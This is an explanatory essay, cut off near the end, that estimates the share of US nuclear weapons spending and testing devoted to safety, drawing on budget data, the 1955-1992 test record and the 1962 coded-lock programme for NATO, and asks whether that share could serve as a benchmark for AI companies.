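# Safety Spending Inside Nuclear Weapons Budgets and Its Use as a Benchmark for AI

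## What nuclear weapons safety is and where it appears in the budget

Nuclear weapons safety, in the broad sense, is the work of keeping nuclear weapons from exploding by accident, keeping thieves and saboteurs away from them, and preventing anyone from setting one off without a lawful order. Every country with nuclear weapons pays for some of this work. The money buys things as different as switches inside warheads, coded locks, fences, armed guards, and radio links to a president. Most of what outsiders know about the cost comes from the United States, which publishes the most detailed figures, but even the US budget has no single line that covers all of this spending.

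The cost also bears on how much companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) should spend on preventing accidents, theft and misuse. These companies have few precedents to look to. Nuclear weapons are an obvious candidate because a government built them at enormous expense, had strong reasons to fear them, and kept at least some records of what it spent. To judge whether the share of US nuclear weapons spending that went to safety shows what share of AI development spending should do so, somebody first has to work out the nuclear share. That depends a good deal on what counts as safety and what counts as nuclear spending.

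### Always and never

A nuclear weapon must detonate on its target when the president orders it to, and it must never detonate anywhere else or for any other reason. Insiders call this the "always/never rule", according to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters. The two requirements conflict. Removing the firing circuit would make a warhead safe but useless, while letting any electrical pulse fire it would make it dependable in war but dangerous to the crew loading it.

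The government calls the "never" side surety. The Department of Energy's current order, *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (August 2026), defines surety as safety, security and use control together. Safety covers the measures that stop an accident, a mistake or a lightning strike from causing a nuclear explosion or scattering radioactive material. Security covers protection against unauthorized access, theft, damage and sabotage, including guards, sensors and the vetting of everyone who works near a weapon. Use control means the devices and procedures that let authorized people use a weapon in time while blocking or delaying everyone else. The best-known example is the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that keeps a weapon inoperable until someone enters the right code.

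Reliability, as distinct from safety, is the probability that a weapon performs as its designers and the military intended. It belongs mainly to the "always" side, although safety devices have to work dependably too. The Department of Defense says that reliability concerns what must work and safety concerns how things fail. For example, designers put a component called a weaklink in the path of the signals that fire the warhead. The warhead cannot detonate without it, and it breaks at a fairly low level of heat or shock. In a burning aircraft, the weaklink fails early, so the warhead can no longer detonate. Safety engineers intend this failure, though it would count as a breakdown in terms of reliability.

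Safety features also take up space inside a warhead that could be used to improve performance. Some weapons do not use insensitive high explosive, a conventional explosive that is very hard to set off by fire or impact, because it is heavier and bulkier than the ordinary kind.

These definitions are less clear-cut in practice. The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), a companion order, requires use control to include measures that help to ensure authorized use as well as measures against unauthorized use. Not all agencies define surety the same way, either. U.S. Air Force doctrine lists safety, security and reliability, and so does *The Safety and Security of Nuclear Weapons*, a paper on an Energy Department site. The handbook's editors acknowledge in a footnote that "surety" has no universally accepted definition.

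Counting reliability as part of surety greatly changes estimates of safety spending. Much of the work at the weapons laboratories consists of checking that old warheads would still function. If reliability counts, most of that work becomes surety spending, and the safety share rises sharply without any new safety measures. The Energy Department's narrower definition is better for measuring safety spending because it excludes work meant to ensure that the weapon detonates when used.

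### The numerical limits

For accidental nuclear explosions, the "never" demand comes with numbers. The Department of Energy sets three design requirements for new and refurbished weapons:

- In normal conditions, meaning the storage, handling and operations that a weapon should come through in full working order, the probability of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime.
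- In abnormal conditions, such as a crash, a fire or a lightning strike, it must not exceed one in a million per credible accident or exposure.
- If the weapon's high explosive goes off starting from a single point, the probability of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million.

The limits for normal and abnormal conditions apply until the weapon receives the signals that enable it to arm, because after that its users presumably intend it to explode.

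The last requirement is called one-point safety. In a modern warhead, a shell of conventional explosive surrounds a core of fissile metal, called the pit, and must squeeze it evenly from all sides. A bullet or a hard landing would more likely set off the explosive at one spot, which squeezes the pit unevenly. The warhead's design must ensure that this uneven squeeze releases almost no nuclear energy, without relying on a removable safing device. The threshold is the energy of four pounds of TNT, roughly one eight-millionth of the Hiroshima bomb's yield.

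The limits for normal and abnormal conditions are older than the order. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) traces them to a letter Carl Walske wrote on 14 March 1968. Walske chaired the Pentagon's liaison committee with the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that then built the warheads. Less than two months before the letter, a B-52 bomber carrying four nuclear weapons had crashed near Thule in Greenland.

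Even if every warhead in an arsenal of 4,000 only just met the lifetime limit, the combined chance of an accidental nuclear explosion in normal conditions would be about four in a million. Wolfgang counts 32 nuclear weapon accidents in American history. If each had involved a single warhead that only just met the limit for abnormal conditions, the combined chance of a nuclear explosion would have been about 32 in a million, eight times as high.

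Proving a failure rate of one in a million by testing would take tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, Wolfgang notes, far more than the factories would ever make for the weapons themselves. Engineers instead put two independent safety devices in series and require each to fail no more than once in a thousand times. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. But the failures may not be independent, since a fire hot enough to defeat one device might defeat the other too. A good part of the money for weapon safety therefore pays for analysis and inspection, often by the same people who check whether the weapon would work.

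The published numbers also cover only nuclear yield, which is one part of surety. When two aircraft collided over Palomares, Spain, in 1966, conventional explosive in the fallen bombs went off. There was no nuclear explosion, but the blasts released radioactive material, and the clean-up removed about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation. The Department of Energy requires designs that reduce such scattering but attaches no public figure to the requirement. It also classifies how long use-control devices must hold off an intruder.

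These rules also don't set a level of spending. Designers have to meet a required probability, and the cost depends on the weapon, the hazard and the method. Some methods cost very little. After the Thule crash, the United States stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air on alert. This removed a major source of accidents and presumably saved fuel, but it would not appear in a record of safety spending.

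### Who pays

Two departments pay for American nuclear weapons. The Energy Department, successor to the Atomic Energy Commission, designs, builds, maintains and dismantles the warheads through the semi-independent National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). The Defense Department (called the Department of War in current government papers) pays for the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry the warheads, and for the communications networks used to send orders to those forces.

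The Congressional Budget Office (2025), which estimates for Congress what government plans will cost, used the two departments' budget requests to put the cost of nuclear forces in fiscal year 2025 at $65.9 billion. The table breaks this down in billions of dollars. The parts do not always add up to the totals because of rounding.

| Purpose | Defense | Energy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles, submarines and bombers, with their warheads | 30.2 | 4.1 | 34.3 |
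| Shorter-range delivery systems, with their warheads | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Weapons laboratories, factories and support | – | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Command, control, communications and early warning | 14.1 | – | 14.1 |
| All nuclear forces | 44.8 | 21.0 | 65.9 |

These sums are budget authority, the money Congress would have to appropriate before the departments could commit it to the plans. Outlays, the money that leaves the Treasury in a given year, can differ considerably because the Energy Department may spend an appropriation over several years. A safety share that divided outlays by budget authority would mix two different measures.

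The table has no row for safety. In the Energy Department's budget, the cost of a safer firing circuit is included in the cost of the warhead or of the laboratory that designed it. Guards and armoured convoys are grouped with supercomputers, weapons physics and federal salaries under "other stewardship and support" ($6.1 billion in 2025). In the Defense Department's budget, most of the cost of guarding a weapon and screening the people around it is part of the cost of running a base or a submarine, because the military has custody of the weapon for most of its life.

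Much of this spending is what accountants call a joint cost, because it serves both safety and another purpose, and any split between the two depends on a convention. For example, inspectors who routinely examine stockpiled warheads look for both safety faults and faults that would keep the weapon from working. Command networks are a larger example, since they exist both to transmit a launch order and to rule out false alarms.

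The safety share of a programme is its spending on safety divided by its total spending, so it depends on what is counted in each figure. Suppose a country spends $20 billion a year on warheads and another $40 billion on missiles, submarines, bombers and command systems. The warhead budget includes $600 million a year to refit old warheads to survive fires. That is 3 percent of the warhead budget and 1 percent of the whole nuclear budget. Now suppose half of the refit money replaces worn-out parts that the factories would have had to replace anyway. An accountant who excludes that half gets 1.5 percent and 0.5 percent. The highest share is six times the lowest, although the work is the same.

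The whole-budget figures also compare spending on one warhead safety programme with everything the country spends on nuclear forces, but leave out what the military itself spends on safety. A fair ratio would include safety spending from every part of the budget counted in the total. Published budgets rarely allow that, which is a reason to prefer the warhead budget as the denominator when the safety work is on warheads. In the United States, the closest thing to a warhead budget is the National Nuclear Security Administration's Weapons Activities account, for which the agency's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests $27.4 billion.

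### Two earlier attempts to add it up

Researchers outside government have twice tried to add up the full cost of nuclear weapons, and neither attempt had a separate category for weapon safety.

The larger attempt was *Atomic Audit*, a book that Stephen Schwartz edited at the Brookings Institution. His summary of its results, *The Hidden Costs of Our Nuclear Arsenal* (Schwartz 1998), put American spending on nuclear weapons from 1940 through 1996 at nearly $5.5 trillion in 1996 dollars. *Nuclear Reckoning*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, put this at roughly 29 percent of all US military spending in the period. Including future clean-up and dismantlement brought the total to $5.8 trillion. Schwartz called the sum a minimum and acknowledged that it involved guesswork. The team assumed that 15 percent of the cost of general-purpose forces, the ordinary army, navy and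 air units that also carried nuclear arms, was nuclear. That assumption accounted for $1.2 trillion of the total, and raising it to 20 percent would have added $400 billion.

Brookings' *Atomic Audit* divides the costs of nuclear weapons into categories that include building the bomb, deploying it, targeting and controlling it, defending against it, dismantling it, and managing its waste. Safety is spread across several of these. It appears briefly in the project's breakdown for a single year, Brookings' *Estimated 1998 Spending on U.S. Nuclear Weapons and Weapons-Related Programs*, which puts "safeguards and security" on the same line as intelligence, arms control technology and nonproliferation.

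Schwartz reported in the book that 86 percent of the money went on launch systems, defences, targeting and control, and described its purpose as ensuring that weapons could be fired on command and, more important, would not go off without a valid order. The figure therefore covers both demands of the always/never rule. Most of it bought bombers, missiles and the like, so it does not show the share spent on safety.

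A decade later, Schwartz and Choubey (2009) did the same for a single year in *Nuclear Security Spending*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They found at least $52.4 billion of appropriations in fiscal year 2008 and divided it into five categories: nuclear forces and their support (55.5 percent), missile defence (17.5 percent), environmental and health costs left over from earlier production (15.8 percent), nuclear threat reduction (9.9 percent), and preparation for a nuclear attack or incident (1.3 percent).

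The 9.9 percent in the study went mostly to securing Russian warheads and weapons material, detecting smugglers at ports and borders, and destroying old Soviet missiles. This work did not make American warheads safer. The study counted the cost of protecting America's own weapons from misuse under nuclear forces, as part of the price of keeping an arsenal. Someone looking for a safety benchmark could easily pick the 9.9 percent by mistake, because Schwartz and Choubey's headline finding was that only 10 percent of the money went toward preventing a nuclear attack by slowing and reversing proliferation.

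The total rests partly on convention. The Defense Department did not track nuclear spending separately, so Schwartz and Choubey started from its account for strategic forces, about $10.1 billion. This was 3.7 percent of the department's spending on combat forces, so they assigned 3.7 percent of its overheads to nuclear weapons. That added $10.9 billion, about a fifth of their total. They had little choice and explain their method openly, but another equally sensible rule would have changed every percentage in the study.

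The study's detailed tables allow one calculation like the invented example, but with real figures. In 2008 the NNSA received $765 million for Defense Nuclear Security, the programme that protects its sites. That was 12 percent of the $6.3 billion Weapons Activities account, 2.6 percent of the $29.1 billion that Schwartz and Choubey assigned to nuclear forces and their support, and 1.5 percent of their $52.4 billion total. These percentages exclude the cost of the troops who guarded weapons in military hands. That cost is part of the Defense Department's $22.5 billion share of the spending on nuclear forces, but the study gives no separate figure for it.

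## Nuclear tests carried out for safety, 1955 to 1992

Between July 1945 and September 1992, the United States detonated 1,149 nuclear devices in tests, and it has since published the main purpose of each. Engineers fired some of them to learn whether a warhead would stay inert in an accident. Counting these shots shows what share of the testing, rather than of the budget, went to safety. An AI company might similarly pledge part of its computing power to safety research.

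### Why designers needed tests

The earliest nuclear weapons were fairly easy to protect against accidents. In most of them, designers kept some or all of the nuclear material away from the conventional explosive, so a crash or fire could set off the explosive without starting a chain reaction.

Mechanical separation became much harder in the mid-1950s, according to *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987), a short history from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. In 1955 the United States first tested a "boosted" trigger for hydrogen bombs, which used small amounts of heavy hydrogen to get more energy out of the same nuclear material. Boosting made warheads smaller and lighter, which mattered a great deal for the missiles then being designed. But in these compact designs, mechanical separation was difficult and sometimes impossible, and it added back some of the bulk that boosting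 had removed. Designers therefore wanted weapons that would be one-point safe even when fully assembled.

They could not calculate whether a design met this requirement, because the computers and physical models of the time were too crude. Laboratory work that did not compress nuclear material was not enough either. The only reliable method was to set off the explosive at one point in a real device and measure the nuclear energy released. A safe design would release essentially none, while an unsafe one might release the equivalent of tons of TNT.

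### The first safety shots

Los Alamos began its safety tests on 1 November 1955 with Project 56, four shots on the desert surface in Nevada. The official catalogue of American tests, the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015), lists their yields as zero, zero, the equivalent of 36 grams of TNT, and one ton. Two safety shots in 1957 had unexpectedly larger yields. Coulomb-B released 300 tons in September, and Coulomb-C released 500 tons in December, about a thirtieth of the Hiroshima yield.

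Some of the early shots also measured how plutonium spreads when a weapon's explosive goes off with little or no nuclear yield. Project 57, in April 1957, was carried out for this purpose and had no nuclear yield.

The catalogue contains 33 safety experiments from November 1955 to October 1958. Nineteen released more than four pounds of TNT equivalent, the threshold in today's one-point requirement. These results suggest that the designers had good reason to worry, but they are not a failure rate for weapons in service, because the laboratories used safety shots while they were still developing new designs.

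Safety tests made up a good deal of the laboratories' testing. Thorn and Westervelt count 29 Los Alamos tests of boosted designs in the 1955, 1956 and 1957 series, more than a third of them for safety. A bad result could also force the laboratory to run more development tests, which would not count as safety tests.

President Eisenhower then announced that American testing would stop on 31 October 1958. In the seven weeks before the deadline, the laboratories fired 37 devices in Nevada. The U.S. Department of Energy classes 18 of them as safety experiments, but Thorn and Westervelt describe the series as almost entirely directed at one-point safety. Some designs appeared to pass and others did not, for reasons nobody yet understood. Meanwhile, the United States kept producing and deploying weapons it believed to be safe.

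### Experiments during the moratorium

With testing suspended, the designers had time to review the results. In June 1959 Robert Osborne and Arthur Sayer of Los Alamos reported that a weapon's behaviour seemed to depend critically on exactly where the explosive began to detonate. A design that had passed with detonation starting at one point might fail if it started at another. They warned that several systems in or about to enter the stockpile "may not be one-point safe".

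The warning cast doubt on four weapon systems that had entered service in 1958. Production of some stopped, and the military severely restricted how crews could handle the weapons. Los Alamos saw only two responsible remedies. One was to redesign the weapons, but that seemed to require nuclear tests, which the moratorium ruled out. The other was to add mechanical safety devices, which were generally unattractive and unworkable in some important cases.

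The laboratory got around this with hydronuclear experiments, which combine real explosive with far too little nuclear material for a nuclear explosion. The experimenters started with an amount of that material that could not react at all, increased it in small steps, and stopped below an agreed limit on the energy released. They could judge from the trend how the complete weapon would behave in an accident.

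Los Alamos proposed this on 26 August 1959. Its director, Norris Bradbury, wanted assurance that the work was "honest and consistent with established national policy" and that the president understood what it involved. John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told Eisenhower that no experiment would release more nuclear energy than a pound of high explosive. Eisenhower approved, and at the end of December Bradbury learned that such an experiment was "not a nuclear weapon test" under the moratorium. The programme went almost unnoticed outside Los Alamos until Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, described it in a 1976 memoir.

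The first experiment took place underground at Los Alamos on 12 January 1960, and eight more followed within a month. A second series, with a different detonation point, ended on 15 March. The team then repeated the process on another stockpiled weapon, and by 1 April it had answered the most urgent questions. The largest nuclear release up to then was equivalent to about a thousandth of a pound of explosive. Los Alamos eventually carried out 35 experiments, and the Livermore laboratory carried out fewer in Nevada. The work ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed full-scale testing and President Kennedy ordered the laboratories to prepare to do the same.

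### What changed in the stockpile

The first weapon that Los Alamos examined needed a safer design. Fortunately, one already existed, and the United States had tested it at full yield before the moratorium. The government could therefore refit stockpiled weapons and change the specifications for new ones, confident that they would still work.

A weapon that was about to enter production had no such alternative. The experiments on it gave what Thorn and Westervelt call "notably discouraging results". Los Alamos could specify a one-point-safe version, but nobody knew what its yield would be in war. The weapon was delayed until well after testing resumed in late 1961, and the laboratory then needed a long series of nuclear tests to find a design that was both safe and adequate.

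Thorn and Westervelt argue that the 1966 accident at Palomares, which produced no nuclear yield, showed the value of the refit. They estimate that an unmodified bomb would have been over a thousand times as likely to cause a significant nuclear explosion, but they do not give the modified bomb's probability. If the modified bomb only just met the government's current limit of one in a million, an unmodified bomb would have had a chance of more than one in a thousand.

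The claim comes from the laboratory that ran the programme, and the details behind it remain classified. Thorn and Westervelt were also making a broader argument, and their main lesson was that a country relying on nuclear weapons can get into serious trouble when it stops testing. Still, their account doesn't flatter the laboratory much. The United States had put weapons into service before it understood why some of its safety tests had failed, and it could fix one of those weapons quickly only because of a test it happened to have done earlier.

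The halted production, the restrictions on handling and the delay to a new weapon were also costs of safety, but they would be hard to find in any record of safety spending. Thorn and Westervelt put no dollar figure on any of them, or on the experiments.

### Counting the safety tests

The U.S. Department of Energy assigns each detonation one primary purpose. It classes 88 as safety experiments, 890 as weapons-related, and 100 as studies of what nuclear explosions do to military systems. The other 71 were joint tests with Britain, trials of peaceful uses, or research on detecting explosions.

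The 88 safety experiments make up 7.7 percent of the 1,149 American nuclear detonations. The official number of tests is lower, at 1,054, because the department counts underground explosions as a single test if they occur within a tenth of a second of each other and inside a circle two kilometres across. Under that definition, 63 tests involved more than one explosion. Dividing 88 by 1,054 gives 8.3 percent, but that compares detonations with tests.

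Counting by test makes little difference. In five tests the laboratories fired two or three safety devices together, so at most 82 of the 1,054 tests, or 7.8 percent, included a safety experiment. The total is not in serious dispute. *United States Nuclear Tests* (Norris and Cochran, 1994), a tally for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, puts the total at 1,051.

The choice of years matters far more, as this count of detonations shows:

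| Period | Safety experiments | All detonations | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1945 to May 1955 | 0 | 64 | 0% |
| November 1955 to October 1958 | 33 | 130 | 25% |
| September 1961 to September 1992 | 55 | 955 | 5.8% |
| Whole period | 88 | 1,149 | 7.7% |

Safety tests made up 49 percent of the final series of 1958, so the average of 7.7 percent does not describe any stage of the programme very well. The laboratories ran no dedicated safety tests while mechanical separation was sufficient, then ran many when a new kind of weapon made separation impractical. After 1961 safety experiments continued at a lower rate. Better computers and models may explain part of the fall, though the catalogue gives no reasons.

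The share also depends on what counts as a safety test. In 1963 the United States and Britain carried out four "storage-transportation" tests in Nevada, which scattered plutonium and had no nuclear yield. The department lists them as joint tests with Britain, though their purpose was safety. The count could also include the whole autumn 1958 series, if Thorn and Westervelt are taken literally, or the hydronuclear experiments, which the catalogue leaves out. The next table adds these groups one at a time.

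| What counts as safety | Safety | All | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detonations with safety as the primary purpose | 88 | 1,149 | 7.7% |
| Plus the four storage-transportation tests | 92 | 1,149 | 8.0% |
| Plus the other 19 shots of autumn 1958 | 111 | 1,149 | 9.7% |
| Plus the 35 Los Alamos hydronuclear experiments | 146 | 1,184 | 12.3% |

The last two rows probably count too much as safety work. "Almost entirely" does not mean all 37 shots, and Los Alamos used some of its hydronuclear experiments to study the properties of nuclear materials. But the table also leaves out Livermore's hydronuclear experiments and the many tests after 1961 that made the delayed weapon safe.

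Whether an experiment counts as a nuclear test is partly a matter of policy. The catalogue lists Venus, a safety shot in February 1958 that released the energy of one gram of TNT, as a nuclear test. It does not list a Los Alamos experiment in June 1961 that released the energy of four-tenths of a pound of TNT, about 180 times as much. An earlier edition, *Announced United States Nuclear Tests*, also expressly excludes 24 physics experiments from 1954 to 1956 that used small amounts of explosive and plutonium.

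### Tests as a measure of effort

Measuring safety work as a share of tests rather than of spending avoids some of the problems with budgets. It requires no correction for inflation and no rule for dividing overheads. It can also show priorities that the test site's annual costs would not. In September and October 1958, the laboratories had a fixed deadline, and every safety shot used staff, instruments and days that might have gone to a new weapon. They still devoted about half of the shots to safety.

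However, a count of tests gives equal weight to very unequal ones. In June 1971, Los Alamos fired a safety experiment called Dexter at the bottom of a 394-foot shaft in Nevada. That November, Livermore tested the warhead of the Spartan missile 5,873 feet beneath an island in Alaska, with a yield of just under five megatons. The catalogue doesn't list costs, but the Alaskan test must have been many times more expensive. Since safety experiments were typically small and fairly shallow, their share of the testing budget was probably lower than their share of the tests.

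Counting only the tests labelled as safety tests can miss safety work. The department notes that a detonation could have several purposes, of which it lists only the main one. The full-yield test that later allowed Los Alamos to refit an unsafe weapon was essential to safety, whatever its label. Safety and development devices also sometimes shared a test. On 16 December 1964 Los Alamos fired a safety experiment named Hoopoe at the same moment as a weapons-related shot named Cassowary, in a separate hole. Any division of that day's costs between safety and weapons development would be arbitrary.

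Counting tests also treats them all as equally important. The 35 hydronuclear experiments at Los Alamos exposed faults in weapons already in service and led to a refit of the stockpile, but the official count of 88 excludes them. Warhead work also included design, production and maintenance, so even if the 7.7 percent share of tests were measured perfectly, safety would not necessarily have taken 7.7 percent of the warhead budget.

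## Coded locks for the weapons in NATO, 1962

The safety experiments dealt with accidents, but by 1960 some members of Congress were worried that someone in Europe might take or fire an American nuclear weapon without the president's permission. They proposed a coded lock called the permissive action link, or PAL. Before President Kennedy ordered these locks for NATO in June 1962, his science adviser estimated the cost of five versions of the programme. We can use those estimates to calculate a safety share for a single purchase and compare it with the cheaper alternatives.

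### Weak custody in Europe

In the late 1950s the United States agreed to provide nuclear weapons for its allies' forces in Europe as well as its own. The ally would own the aircraft or missile, and American soldiers would hold the warhead until war came. American law forbade any foreign government to possess a US nuclear weapon. The arrangement became harder to reconcile with that law in 1960, when NATO's supreme commander put allied strike forces on quick reaction alert, with complete nuclear weapons already aboard their planes and missiles.

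According to a 1978 Pentagon history of weapon custody (posted online by the Nautilus Institute, 2015), NATO's military headquarters reconciled the two by taking "custody" to mean that anyone without authority would have to use force to get a weapon, but it did not specify how much.

In November and December 1960, five members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the nuclear programme, visited more than fifteen nuclear sites in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. In a letter to Kennedy the following February, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961) called the American custody system "fictional" and warned of accidents and unauthorized use.

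The physicist Harold Agnew of Los Alamos travelled with them as a consultant. *Harold M. Agnew* (Garwin, 2015), a memoir by his friend, describes what they saw at bases where allied pilots sat on alert, such as those in Germany. The safeguard against a pilot starting a war on his own was one American soldier with an automatic rifle at the end of the runway, whose job was to shoot at any nuclear-armed aircraft that tried to take off. Some missiles needed two keys to launch, one held by an American and one by an allied officer, so American control depended on a single key. At one base the inspectors found that the crews relied on commercial telephone lines to reach the supreme commander in Paris.

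The inspectors were not neutral. In a summary of their report, the State Department complained that they "found what many of them hoped to find". The committee had been quarrelling with the department for a year over whether allies had in effect gained joint possession of American weapons, and loose custody helped its case. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, saw little wrong with the existing arrangements, according to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, a reprinted commentary on declassified papers. But the Pentagon's own history mostly supports the inspectors, and suggests that their report may be why the Defense Department lost its fight over who controlled the weapons.

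The inspectors' recommendations included a permissive action link on every weapon in NATO Europe. Fred Iklé, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, had proposed such a coded lock in 1958, though Agnew learned of this only in 2012. Agnew raised the idea with engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the non-nuclear parts of warheads, and later with Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser.

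In May 1961 Kennedy let the military send more nuclear weapons abroad for American forces but froze new deliveries for allied forces. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, the freeze lasted until there were plans to install coded locks. In April 1962 Kennedy issued an order lifting the freeze and directing the Atomic Energy Commission to develop and produce locks for the allies' weapons as soon as it could.

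The locks therefore made each weapon harder to misuse, but they also made it politically easier to put more weapons in places where someone might misuse them. Garwin recalls an Air Force commander who came to support the locks because he realised they would let him deploy weapons more widely. The locks are thus a joint cost of safety and deployment, even though they look like about as pure a safety purchase as a nuclear budget contains.

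### What the locks could do

The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) consists of Kennedy's decision, issued on 6 June as National Security Action Memorandum 160 (NSAM 160), and the advice behind it, which Wiesner sent him in a memorandum on 29 May.

Wiesner described two kinds of lock. Bombs for aircraft and warheads for longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock, which opened when it received a preset number. Some older bombs could not easily take this device, so as a stopgap they would get a mechanical combination lock that kept anyone from fitting a plug the bomb needed to arm. Crews with short-range missiles and nuclear artillery shells would keep the corresponding plugs in special safes.

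He then listed four things that such a lock might be for, in rising order of technical difficulty:

1. Stopping "an individual psychotic" from using a weapon.
2. Meeting the legal and political requirements of American control.
3. Preventing American or allied forces from using weapons without authority in a crisis or in battle.
4. Making sure that a weapon would be useless to an organized group or a foreign power that seized it.

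Wiesner thought existing precautions already partly achieved the first aim and that the locks would add "further and probably decisive" protection. He was nearly as confident about the third, writing that the locks would "certainly deter" unauthorized use by the forces holding the weapons. He did not assess the second aim because law and politics were outside his review. The available equipment could not fully achieve the fourth, which would require further development.

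So the locks would not fully protect the weapons from seizure, which was one of the committee's main concerns. Chet Holifield, the congressman who led the tour, later said that Agnew had suggested an electronic device partly with a "Colonel's Revolt" in mind, meaning a mutiny by officers of an allied army. A lock would presumably have slowed the mutineers, but Wiesner's claim for the equipment was more modest than the one that had helped win support for it.

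He took the best equipment that already existed, judged what it was good for, and worked out how fast the government could install it, instead of setting an aim and asking what it would cost to achieve. This was a sensible way to run a crash programme, but it means that the price reflects what was available in 1962 rather than what adequate protection would have cost.

### Five options and their prices

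At Wiesner's request, the Atomic Energy Commission estimated the cost and completion date of five programmes. The costs below are in millions of dollars. The 1963 column shows what the commission expected to spend in that fiscal year, which began in July 1962.

| Option | Weapons covered | Completion | 1963 cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey, and bombs for allied aircraft on quick reaction alert | June 1963 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
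| II | All weapons assigned to allied forces, except those for British systems based in Britain | October 1963 | 7.8 | 8.1 |
| III | All weapons assigned to allied forces, British ones included | December 1963 | 8.7 | 10.2 |
| IV | Option III plus weapons for US forces committed to NATO, except those on US systems based in Britain | March 1964 | 10.7 | 15.2 |
| V | Option IV plus weapons for US forces in Britain and on aircraft carriers in European waters | August 1964 | 10.7 | 23.4 |

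Wiesner called the cost "relatively small" and told Kennedy he could decide on policy grounds alone. Kennedy picked the fifth option, the largest and slowest.

Locks for every weapon assigned to an allied force would have cost $10.2 million. The other $13.2 million, or 56 percent of the programme, went on weapons held by American forces. Most of the money therefore bought protection against whatever might go wrong in American units.

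Diplomacy may have influenced the choice. A commentary reprinted by OpEdNews suggests that the White House dropped the first option because singling out some allies seemed unfair. NSAM 160 required the defence secretary to consult the State Department about the political problems of having separate American and allied weapons. Wiesner's third aim also explains the choice. He named "our own" forces alongside allied ones as possible sources of unauthorized use, and only the last two options covered American forces.

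One weapon, the Davy Crockett, stayed outside the programme because the locks turned out to be too heavy for it. It was a small nuclear projectile that infantrymen fired from a recoilless gun. Wiesner noted that its size and its possible position near the front made it difficult to include. In that position, it might well have been among the first weapons to be overrun.

### The locks as a share of nuclear spending

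These costs can be compared with total spending on strategic nuclear weapons systems in 1963. *Memorandum from Johnson to Bundy, June 21*, sent to Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, gives that total as $9.0 billion, with $8.5 billion spent by the Defense Department and $0.5 billion by the Atomic Energy Commission. The heading omits the year, but columns for 1962, 1963 and 1964 suggest that Johnson wrote it in June 1963.

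The full $23.4 million equals 0.26 percent of all strategic spending, or 4.7 percent of the commission's part. The commission's part is the closer comparison because the commission was paying for the locks, but to a president looking at the whole cost of nuclear forces, the amount would have been negligible.

Neither percentage is a fair annual safety share, for two reasons. The first is that $23.4 million was the cost of the whole programme, which would run into a second fiscal year, while $9.0 billion was the cost of a single year. Using Wiesner's figure for expected spending in 1963, $10.7 million, corrects this and roughly halves both percentages, to 0.12 percent and 2.1 percent.

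The other, harder problem is that the numerator and denominator mostly cover different weapons. The locks went on theatre weapons, the bombs, shells and shorter-range missiles meant for fighting in and around Europe. Johnson's total covers strategic forces, such as long-range bombers, Minuteman missiles and the Polaris missiles carried by submarines. A proper ratio would divide the cost of the locks by the cost of the nuclear forces in Europe, but Johnson's memorandum does not give the latter figure.

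An estimate by Defence Secretary Robert McNamara's staff offers a rough way to widen the total. McNamara had told a meeting in Athens that the United States spent $15 billion on nuclear forces, a number that Johnson says "was pulled out of the air". McNamara's staff could get near it only by adding about $3 billion for the tactical air force and $2 billion for aircraft on carriers, on the grounds that both could carry nuclear weapons. Adding the same $5 billion to the 1963 figure brings it to about $14 billion. The new total includes much of the force that received the locks, but also a great deal of ordinary air power.

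| Total spending used as the denominator | Whole programme ($23.4 million) | 1963 spending only ($10.7 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission, strategic weapons ($0.5 billion) | 4.7% | 2.1% |
| All strategic forces ($9.0 billion) | 0.26% | 0.12% |
| Strategic forces plus tactical and carrier aircraft (about $14 billion) | 0.17% | 0.08% |

The highest figure in the table is about sixty times the lowest. Even the 4.7 percent is approximate, because Johnson rounded the commission's spending to the nearest tenth of a billion. The true figure could be anywhere from about 4.3 to 5.2 percent.

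The cost of the locks is also in some doubt. Garwin, who worked on the programme with Wiesner, writes that the White House later put it at $20,000 for each of 7,000 weapons in Europe, or $140 million. That is about six times Wiesner's estimate of $23.4 million, and would raise the one-time share of the commission's strategic spending to 28 percent. At $20,000 each, $23.4 million would have bought locks for only 1,170 weapons.

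Wiesner's number is the better guide to what Kennedy thought he was buying, because it dates from the week before the decision and the administration then asked Congress for almost exactly the same sum, $23.3 million. Garwin's figure, written half a century later, could still be closer to the final cost, because the stock of weapons in Europe was growing and the mechanical locks were only meant as a stopgap. Neither man says how much the government finally spent.

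Both estimates also omit some costs. Wiesner's covers the commission's equipment and installation but not research on more advanced locks, which the commission would fund from money it already had. The memorandum includes no separate sum for the officers who would look after the codes or for the communications needed to get them to crews in war.

### Objections to haste

The government was buying the locks in a hurry. Taylor's *Work Being Done on the Permissive Link* (1962), a report on a visit to the laboratories, describes a simple combination lock from Sandia that would be ready for the Jupiter missiles that autumn. The Livermore laboratory was working on a more sophisticated system, but it was several years from ready and would not fit weapons already built. Taylor also found that nobody had told the scientists which weapons to protect, by when, or who would hold the codes, so they had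 been setting their own objectives.

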